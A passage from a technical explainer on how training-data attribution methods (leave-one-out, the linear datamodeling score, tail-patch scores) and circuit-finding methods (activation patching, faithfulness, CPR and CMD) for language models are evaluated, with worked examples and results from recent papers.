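They averaged the measured effects and the attribution scores over the seeds, then computed the rank correlation between the two for each of 487 test passages. The mean correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. A correlation of 0.40 leaves a lot of room for improvement, but noise may account for some of the shortfall, because the effect of one passage in a thousand is small compared with the noise that remains after averaging over 50 seeds.

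Removing a group of training examples has a larger effect than removing one. The tester deletes the top-ranked examples for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much worse it does on that query. Li and colleagues tested two attribution methods, LoRIF and LoGRA, this way, with ten test passages and a full corpus of 232,585 training passages. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. Deleting the top-ranked quarter of the corpus raised perplexity by an average of 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA. Deleting the lowest-ranked quarter reduced it by 4.2 for LoRIF and 4.1 for LoGRA. When they deleted only 128 passages, they could not tell the two methods apart.

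Li and colleagues point out that these changes reflect both the deleted passages and shorter training. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so a smaller corpus meant fewer training steps. The comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA is still fair, because they deleted the same number of passages for each method. Shorter training is also unlikely to explain the improvement after deleting the lowest-ranked passages, since it normally makes a model worse.

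The brittleness test counts how many top-ranked examples must be deleted before a prediction flips. In the Warsaw example, suppose that training on C and D alone gives an output of −0.3. A method that ranks A and B highest then needs only two deletions to change the answer to "Kraków". Following the LOO effects would mean deleting C first, A second and B third, and the answer would flip only after the third deletion. A smaller count is better, but the count also depends on how confident the model was initially, so it is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same predictions.

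### The linear datamodeling score

Each method has its own top-ranked group for each query, so group removal needs new training runs for every combination of method and query. Li and colleagues' experiment covered ten queries, two methods, both ends of the ranking, four group sizes and three seeds, which required 480 runs on reduced data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses models retrained after removing random groups instead, so the same models can be used to test every method on every query.

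1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of the examples.
2. Train models on each subset with several random seeds, and average their outputs for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks (the Spearman correlation).
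5. Do the same for the other queries and average the correlations.

For a query $q$ and subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\operatorname{Spearman}\Bigl(\bigl\{F_q(S_m)\bigr\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i(q)\Bigr\}_{m=1}^{M}\Bigr)$$

where $F_q(S_m)$ is the average output of models trained on $S_m$, and $\tau_i(q)$ is the attribution score of example $i$.

The next table shows all six ways of keeping two of the four Warsaw documents, with ranks in parentheses. An imaginary attribution method gives A, B, C and D scores of 5, 4, 2 and −1. The last column uses the exact LOO effects as scores.

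| Documents kept | Output after retraining | Sum of the method's scores | Sum of the LOO effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 2.1 (1) | 7 (2) | 0.7 (1) |
| B, C | 2.0 (2) | 6 (3) | 0.6 (2) |
| A, B | 1.5 (3) | 9 (1) | 0.1 (4) |
| A, D | 1.1 (4) | 4 (4) | −0.3 (5) |
| B, D | 1.0 (5) | 3 (5) | −0.4 (6) |
| C, D | −0.3 (6) | 1 (6) | 0.2 (3) |

The imaginary method gets an LDS of 0.83 and the LOO effects get 0.66, even though the method's scores would fail a LOO test and the LOO effects would be perfect in one. No scores could reach an LDS of 1 in this example, because the correct order puts the pair B and C above the pair A and B, which requires a higher score for C than for A, but also puts A and D above C and D, which requires a higher score for A than for C.

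Scores on real models are much lower. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models on each of 100 random halves of their corpus. The highest LDS was 0.39, from EK-FAC, an influence-function method that recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. The best versions of LoRIF and LoGRA reached 0.34 and 0.31. EK-FAC took 20 hours to process the queries, while LoRIF took about five minutes once it had stored its gradients.

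### What the retraining costs

Park and colleagues estimate that LDS requires 100 to 500 trained models, which is feasible for GPT-2 small but not for much larger systems. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single text-to-image model needs about 8 GPU-days of training before its images are even minimally meaningful, and that LDS often takes 64 or more retrainings. At that rate, 64 retrainings would take about 512 GPU-days, or 17 months on one GPU. Using five seeds per subset would multiply that by five.

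The retrained models do not depend on the attribution method, so other researchers can reuse their outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, published the outputs of 12,000 small image classifiers trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They also published outputs from 8,000 BERT models for QNLI, a language-understanding task, and 8,000 GPT-2 small models for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Anyone can evaluate a new attribution method in these three settings without retraining the models. The drawback is that researchers may come to judge the field's progress by results on a few small models.

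People who want to explain their own model get no such help, and they may need it to tune the attribution method. Influence-function methods usually add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian (the matrix $H$ of second derivatives) before inverting it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, found that raising this constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one common version. They also explain why LDS fell in the original TRAK results when the method kept more dimensions of each gradient. With a larger constant, the extra dimensions helped.

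The best settings differed between data sets, so a developer cannot just copy them from a paper. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way of choosing the constant without retraining, which worked well in their tests. Still, their results give reason to distrust small differences on an LDS leaderboard, since one method may win only because someone tuned it more carefully.

### Noise from the random seed

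LDS compares the predictions with an average over seeds, but an average over a few seeds still contains noise. This noise pushes the correlation towards zero, however good the attribution scores are. Vary and colleagues work out by how much. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance in output that comes from training on different subsets, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance that comes from different seeds on the same subset, and $R$ the number of seeds per subset. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged. But it raises the variance of the output from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A Pearson correlation, the ordinary kind, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

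$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{noise-free}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

The ratio $\lambda$ varies greatly between tasks. Vary and colleagues' median estimates are 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for WikiText-2 and 0.19 for QNLI. The next table shows the effect on a true correlation of 0.50.

| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
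|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using more subsets would not fix this, because the formula holds even with an unlimited number of them. An LDS of 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and one of 0.48 on WikiText-2 may therefore reflect equally good attribution. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because for any one query the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor. The noise should rarely change the methods' ranking, but it does make small differences harder to detect.

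For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, the choice of random seed causes more than three times as much variance in the output as the choice of which half of the data to train on. The seed may therefore explain much of why one particular classifier made a mistake. LDS compares attribution scores with an average over training runs, so a method can't improve its LDS by explaining the seed's effect.

### Three corrections

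Vary and colleagues correct for training noise by estimating its variance and subtracting it. With at least two seeds per subset, the spread between models trained on the same subset gives an estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. In the CIFAR-10 example with two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of $1+3.43/2=2.715$, in units of $\sigma_F^2$. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 1, and recomputing the correlation with this smaller variance raises it from 0.30 back to 0.50.

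Without the correction, adding more subsets stops reducing the error once it reaches a floor set by the noise. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging over 20 seeds still left a bias that the two-seed correction substantially reduced. Halving the theoretical error bound takes four times as many training runs with the correction, compared with about eight times as many with plain averaging, even when those runs are divided in the best way between seeds and subsets.

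Many published scores use five seeds, so they include some of this bias. To make a new result comparable, Vary and colleagues remove all the noise and then put back the amount that five seeds would leave. Two seeds per subset were enough, and across their three settings the procedure matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings.

Attribution scores are noisy too, since an influence function gives different results for two models trained with different seeds. Researchers often average the scores from several models, which tends to raise LDS but adds to the cost. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in the scores, the correlation $\rho_K$ for an average over $K$ models gives a forecast for a larger number $E$:

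$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

Forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured values, except for one noisy version of TRAK, which needed five models. A developer can use the forecast to decide whether a larger average is worth computing.

The last correction deals with a bias in the Spearman correlation itself when there are few subsets. On average, a sample of $M$ subsets gives

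$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho]=\frac{(M-2)\,\rho+3\tau}{M+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is usually closer to zero. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.50, then $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. Four subsets would give 0.39 on average and 32 subsets 0.47. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, because it pulls in the same direction for all of them. Vary and colleagues solve the equation for $\rho$ and plug in the sample values. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. They used 40 seeds per subset in this experiment, so the saving is from 3,840 models to 1,280, which is still a large number.

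These corrections are approximate. The noise formula applies to Pearson correlations, but LDS uses Spearman correlations, and converting one into the other assumes a joint normal distribution. The data for QNLI and WikiText-2 depart from that distribution even after averaging over seeds. Still, the average conversion error was below 0.006 in each of 220 combinations of data set, method and averaging, so the approximation seems good enough for these tasks. Whether it is good enough for much larger models is unknown.

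### Is retraining a gold standard?

Berdoz and colleagues describe the effect of removing an example and retraining as the gold-standard definition of influence. If the output reliably changes when a document is removed, that is good evidence that the document influenced it. The lack of such a change is weaker evidence that the document contributed nothing.

In the Warsaw example, LOO gives A an effect of 0.1 and B an effect of 0, yet the model answers "Kraków" without them. They are redundant in the same way as "superb" and "brilliant" in the film review. Large corpora repeat common facts many times, so LOO would find almost no effect for any one copy. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a general version with four groups of training data. Let $z_i$ be 1 if group $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A model that needs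 one fact from group 1 or 2 and another from group 3 or 4 answers correctly when

$$v=(z_1+z_2-z_1z_2)(z_3+z_4-z_3z_4)$$

equals 1. With all four groups present, removing any single one leaves $v$ at 1, so all four LOO effects are zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together brings $v$ down to 0.

The opposite problem arises when the groups complement each other. If a question requires all four groups, then $v=z_1z_2z_3z_4$, and removing any one of them makes the model fail. LOO then gives each group an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 4 even though the output is 1.

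A little redundancy is less of a problem for LDS, because about a quarter of random halves contain neither of two given documents. But that fraction falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If ten documents state the same fact, only about one random half in a thousand lacks them all, so an experiment with 100 subsets will probably never produce a model that has not seen the fact. Park, Lai and colleagues make a similar objection for image generators. A model can learn a common visual concept from the few remaining examples, so its output hardly changes until enough examples are gone, and then it changes sharply. They describe LDS as removing the highest-scoring half of the data. LDS normally uses random halves, which leave more of the relevant pictures in place, so the objection applies even more strongly.

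LDS also assumes that the effects of training examples add up, since it predicts the output for a subset of the training data by summing the examples' scores. Park and colleagues chose this rule because most attribution methods already imply it. Additivity is an axiom for Shapley values and datamodels, and influence functions imply it because they are linear approximations. The assumption is therefore fair to existing methods, though it may not hold for the models they explain.

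Heidari and colleagues measured how wrong additive formulas can be. They trained small models on chains of three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups, some of which taught the same step and some of which taught different steps. They fitted several formulas to predict a model's performance from the groups in its training data. The best additive formula had a normalised error of 0.69 when fitted to 512 training subsets, where 0 is perfect and always guessing the average gives about 1. Doubling the number of subsets only reduced the error to 0.67, so the error came from the form of the formula rather than a shortage of data. A formula that allows for combinations of groups reached 0.07 with the same 1,024 subsets.

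They designed that task to contain strong interactions, and the gap was smaller elsewhere. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on facts about sport and music, the additive formula explained 58% of the variance in results and their own formula explained 67%. The two were close for a news classifier. An additive test therefore seems reasonable for ordinary classification, but much less so for questions that require combining several facts. However, those experiments used a few large groups of examples, and the effects of individual examples may be closer to additive.

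### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions often do badly in both LOO and LDS tests on neural networks. They may be inaccurate, or they may be reasonably accurate estimates of something else. The formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, whereas LOO removes the example and retrains from scratch, which can lead to a different solution.

*If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) breaks the difference between influence function estimates and leave-one-out (LOO) retraining into five sources of error. Some come from the mathematics, such as using a linear approximation. Others arise because LOO restarts training from the beginning, or because real networks stop before training has converged. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often match a different quantity well, which they call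 the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the result of adjusting the trained network to fit one example less well, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were.

This other quantity can identify training examples to which the current model is sensitive, and Bae and colleagues suggest using it to find mislabelled ones. But a copyright holder cannot use it to learn what the model would have produced if a book had never been in the corpus. Scores that match retraining poorly fail to answer that question, whatever else they may approximate.

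*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as producing a distribution of possible models, and attribution as predicting how that distribution changes with the data. It shows that influence functions arise in this framework without the usual assumption of a bowl-shaped loss. On this view, comparison with a single retrained model is a bad test because it mixes the effect of the data with the randomness of one run. Li and colleagues followed this reasoning when they averaged both LOO effects and attribution scores over 50 seeds.

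### The tail-patch score

Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model a hundred times to test an attribution method would take too much compute. The main substitute is the tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each query, the tester trains the finished model for one more step on the examples that the method ranked highest, then measures how much more likely the query's text becomes. A good ranking should produce a large increase.

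It measures something different from removal, however. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a training example $z$, the change in the loss on query $q$ is approximately

$$\Delta L(q)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

This is the effect of one more training step on the example at the end of training. An example that the model has already learned thoroughly has a small gradient, so another step on it changes little, even if the model could never have answered without it. The formula also contains only gradients, so the test may favour gradient-based methods.

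Li and colleagues compared tail-patch scores with LDS on GPT-2 small and found a strong linear relationship across methods and settings, but they give no correlation coefficient. The clearest exception was RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations are to that of the query. Li and colleagues suspect this is because RepSim ignores gradients. Each point in their comparison is one method at one setting, so part of the trend may come from both scores rising when the same method uses less compressed gradients. That would justify using the tail-patch score to tune a gradient method, but it is weaker support for using it to compare different kinds of methods.

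Li and colleagues then used the score for two models where they could not compute LDS. On OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, one step on LoRIF's top examples raised the probability of the query's text by 0.99%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA. On Apertus-70B the figures were 0.39% and 0.18%. They tuned the step size by hand for each model, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful. Using the score here also assumes that its agreement with retraining, which was found on a model with 124 million parameters, holds for a model more than 500 times as large.

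They also had a language model rate the relevance of each method's top-ranked training example on a scale from 1 to 5. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGRA averaged 2.49. This test also takes little compute, but relevance is closer to plausibility than to influence. RepSim, which looks for similar passages, had an LDS of only 0.01 on GPT-2 small, so at least one kind of similarity was almost useless for predicting the results of retraining.

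Berdoz and colleagues used a version of the tail-patch score that counts any change in probability, up or down. They trained one small language model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts. The literary model's results show why the test needs a random control. One training step on randomly chosen passages changed the probability of the query's text by 43% to 54%, depending on how many passages they used. Passages chosen by TrackStar, a gradient method, changed it by 51% to 62%, so its high scores were barely better than chance.

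Their own method scored between 98% and 471% on the same model. This comparison may be somewhat generous, because the method closely resembles the test. The method trains the model on the query and measures changes in the loss on training examples, while the tail-patch score trains on the examples and measures the change on the query.

Berdoz and colleagues therefore checked the result by retraining. For four generated sentences, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and retrained the literary model from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their own method consistently led to a higher loss on the sentences than removing those chosen by TrackStar, by a text-embedding search or by BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. They show the agreement between the tail-patch scores and the losses after retraining in a plot, but do not report a correlation. Four sentences are also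 too few to establish how often the two tests agree.

The check did not include the Wikipedia model, which had the most surprising tail-patch scores. For that model, a training step on the passage BM25 ranked highest changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for Berdoz and colleagues' method and 4% for TrackStar. Only retraining without those passages could show whether keyword matching had found the passages the model learned the fact from, or just passages worded so similarly that training on them again makes the sentence more likely.

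## Replacing activations to test claims about model components

Counterfactual tests of model components don't require retraining. A researcher can replace an attention head's output while the model computes an answer, without changing the weights. The hard parts are choosing the replacement activation and judging a claim about many components at once.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". Activation patching also needs a second sentence, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, creates by changing the second "John" to a new name. The result, "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", has no single right ending.

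The experimenter measures the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". With invented numbers, the test goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run it on the Bob sentence and store every activation. The logit difference is 0.2, because neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs twice and the model has little reason to prefer one of them.
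3. Run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value stored in step 2. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered value.
4. The logit difference is now 2.2, so the head's effect is 0.8.

The two sentences differ only in whether "John" is repeated, so the test finds the components that carry this information. A head that only helps the model predict that a name should come next does the same thing in both sentences, so patching it changes nothing. The choice of second sentence therefore largely determines what the test measures. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the two names and altering the sentence template can make different heads look necessary. We cannot tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the underlying mechanism also differs.

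Patching also works in the other direction, starting from the Bob sentence and inserting activations from the original. Researchers call the first direction noising and the second denoising. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write the two effects as

$$\text{noising}=Y(a,M(a))-Y(a,M(a')),\qquad \text{denoising}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a',M(a'))$$

where $a$ is the original sentence, $a'$ is the altered one, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the logit difference when the model reads $a$ but the components $M$ take their values from $a'$. Noising tests whether the components are necessary, and denoising tests whether they are sufficient. The two can disagree completely. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the answer in full. If the model needs both heads, noising either one destroys the answer and denoising either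 one achieves nothing.

Exact patching needs one run per component, which is easy for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Testing every edge, or connection between components, takes far longer. Mueller and colleagues allowed each method one week, and exact edge patching was feasible for only three of their eleven combinations of model and task. Attribution patching needs the same few passes however many edges there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG, which is based on Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences. Mueller and colleagues use five points, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but the amount still doesn't depend on the number of edges.

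For one head in the indirect-object circuit, Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4.

### Zero, mean and resampled replacement

The value stored from the Bob sentence is a resampled replacement, meaning an activation the model produced on another input. The two common alternatives are zero and the component's average over a set of inputs. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 5 on ordinary text, but is 6 on the original sentence and 4 on the Bob sentence.

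| Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 |
| Resampled | 4 | −2 |

Setting the activation to zero removes the information specific to this sentence, but it also removes the constant 5 that later layers have always received. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. Using the mean keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies. Resampling replaces the original information with information from another sentence, which can push the model toward a different answer. A fourth option, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant that harms the model's performance least.

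An advantage of resampling is that the model does produce the replacement values, unlike the grey patches used in a deletion test. But the combination of activations can still be out-of-distribution, because the replacement value comes from one sentence and the surrounding activations from another.

### Circuit faithfulness, CPR and CMD

To test a whole circuit, the experimenter keeps its components, replaces all the others and checks how much of the model's performance remains. Mueller and colleagues define circuit faithfulness as

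$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. In the example, $m(N)=3.0$ and $m(\varnothing)=0.2$. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.44 has a faithfulness of 0.8. One with a logit difference of 3.7 has a faithfulness of 1.25, so it prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This can happen because the full model contains "Negative Name Mover" heads that push the names' scores down, and a circuit that omits them gives a more decided answer.

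Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. MIB therefore has two summary scores, both computed over circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits perform, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from matching the full model, so zero is best. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 when they contain up to half of the model's edges and 1 when they contain more. Its CPR is 1.25 and its CMD is 0.25. If the smaller circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 instead, the CPR falls to 0.75 but the CMD is still 0.25.

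Mueller and colleagues use the same attribution scores to build a different circuit for each measure. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, which should help performance. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, because an edge that makes the right answer less likely is also part of how the model works.

In practice they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. The interval between the last two points, 50% and 100%, covers half the range of sizes. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness until every edge is included therefore still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random circuits get. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that circuits with 1% to 2% of the components get the same weight as circuits with 50% to 51%, although the aim is to find small circuits.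 They propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise CPR for rewarding circuits that outperform the full model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method trained on MIB's tasks and reports its average CPR on them. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, they found that this method's circuits substantially outperform the full model, which raises CPR but worsens CMD. Their own method beat the released Matryoshka circuits on CMD. Someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers should probably give CMD priority, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left something out.

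### The case for the mean

The choice of replacement can change which circuit looks best. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the faithfulness of four circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The first is the published 26-head circuit, which researchers found by hand. The other three come from ACDC, which prunes edges that patching shows to matter little; EAP-IG; and Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

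| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When activations are replaced with resampled ones, the Edge Pruning circuit matches the model's average logit difference, while the manual circuit recovers less than two thirds of it. When they are replaced with their mean, the manual circuit comes close to the model's average logit difference and the Edge Pruning circuit exceeds it by almost half.

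Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, argue for replacing activations with their mean. They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero to make the circuits small enough to read. In one task, the code creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between ".add" and "+=" after the variable's name. The model copies the name to the place where the code creates the variable, then uses the copy to look up the type.

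Each pair of prompts in this task differs in the variable's type but uses the same name. Patching therefore replaces the copied name with an identical one, so the copying step looks irrelevant and the circuit omits it. Mean replacement erases the name, so a circuit without the copying step fails. Gao and colleagues report that good scores were much easier to get with patching in early experiments, but that they found the circuits unsatisfying on inspection.

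Gao and colleagues also answer the usual objections, which come from causal scrubbing, a stricter test that requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant component takes any value it had during training. The mean is only one value, and it may be an unnatural one. They reply that an unnatural value matters only if the circuit depends on a component that it leaves out. In that case the value should hurt performance much more often than help it, so errors would mostly make a circuit look worse than it is. They concede that the mean is a weaker standard and that their circuits do not fully meet the stricter one. They also removed only the circuit and confirmed that the model then failed at the task.

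Gao and colleagues' example is convincing about completeness. Their claim that unnatural values rarely help is harder to reconcile with the Edge Pruning circuit's score of 1.49, which means that replacing everything outside the circuit with averages produced a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model has. Their models may behave differently, though, because the Edge Pruning circuit comes from an ordinary model and they average over all of the training text rather than over prompts for one task.

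### Exact patching against its approximations

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on sentence completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, using four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. All their evaluations used resampled activations. They also included a fifth model whose correct circuit they knew, following InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024. InterpBench models are small networks trained so that chosen components carry out a specified computation. The one in MIB has six layers with four heads each and solves the indirect-object task.

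On this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The next table shows the results for every case where exact edge patching was feasible. The UGS method learns which edges to keep by replacing many at once.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, names: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CPR | CMD | InterpBench |
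|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

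Exact patching performed best on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD was far worse than that of the estimates meant to approximate it, and on the InterpBench model exact patching did worse than random scores. EAP-IG (inputs), which varies only the model's input between the two sentences, performed best overall.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its scores noisier. It also measures each edge with all the others intact, whereas a small circuit has to work with nearly all the others replaced. EAP-IG may have an advantage because it takes gradients at points between the two sentences, where every component has moved partway towards its replacement value. But joint effects can't be the whole explanation, since UGS replaces many edges together and did not come first overall either.

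Scores computed with resampled activations also gave better circuits than scores computed with means or optimal constants. This is weak evidence about which replacement is best, because the evaluation used resampled activations too.

Later work improved on these results partly by choosing edges more carefully. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods that three teams entered in a public competition on MIB. One team dropped edges whose EAP-IG scores had an unstable sign, positive for some samples of a task and negative for others. Another averaged the scores of three kinds of attribution patching and a learned pruning method. On the indirect-object task, the combined scores reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, both higher than exact patching. Zhang and Wang's corrected version of attribution patching,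 which accounts for curvature as well as slope, beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings.

### Backups that hide the main components

A well-studied example in GPT-2 small shows why the effects of patching components one at a time may not predict the effect of patching them together. If a researcher disables the Name Mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, "Backup Name Mover" heads copy it instead. Patching a single Name Mover therefore has little effect, although the model normally relies on it.

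Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to two children throwing stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, but without her throw Billy's stone would have broken it a moment later. A simple counterfactual test therefore implies that Suzy's throw made no difference. The remedy is to ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw if Billy's stone still had not hit the bottle. In a model, this means patching a component while holding later components at the values they had on the original sentence, so that they cannot compensate. With ordinary noising, the main Name Movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With later components held fixed, the main Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

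In real models nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices and use gradients to learn which sets of components are worth testing.

Changing the replacement value does not solve this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings identify the backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75 with zero, mean, resampled and random Gaussian replacements. A ranking that accounts for what happens when other heads are missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with the same four replacements.

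High faithfulness shows that a circuit can support the behaviour, but backup components might support it just as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also remove the circuit and measure how much performance drops. They subtract the average damage to other tasks, because removing a head that the model needs for everything would otherwise count as a success.

### Faithful circuits that miss the model's mistakes

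Faithfulness is usually averaged over many prompts, so if a model is good at a task, its few mistakes have little effect on the average. Zhang, Geng and colleagues checked the mistakes separately. On the indirect-object task, they recorded whether GPT-2 small preferred the right name or the repeated one, and whether each circuit made the same choice. With mean replacement, the four circuits in the earlier table agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. The manual circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although its faithfulness was 0.96.

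The gap could simply be because the model favours its answer by only a small margin when it errs, so any small disturbance changes its choice. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared errors only with correct answers that had similarly small margins, several gaps on other tasks shrank, but a gap remained on the indirect-object task for every circuit and replacement they tried.

They then looked for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence raised the manual circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new data, and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Matched random additions did worse, so the original circuit probably left out parts of the model that help produce its mistakes. A developer who wanted to know why the model chose a wrong name would have learned little from the original circuit, despite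 its high faithfulness.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Choosing the more faithful of two circuits makes sense only if the more faithful one is usually better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would have an unfair advantage. For each circuit they measured two things:

- Faithfulness, on 100 prompts. Here this means how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when the rest of the model has zero, mean or resampled activations.
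- Behaviour, on 100 different prompts. This is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, always with resampled activations.

A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score does worse on behaviour. The comparison used four tasks with published circuits and ten InterpBench models with known circuits.

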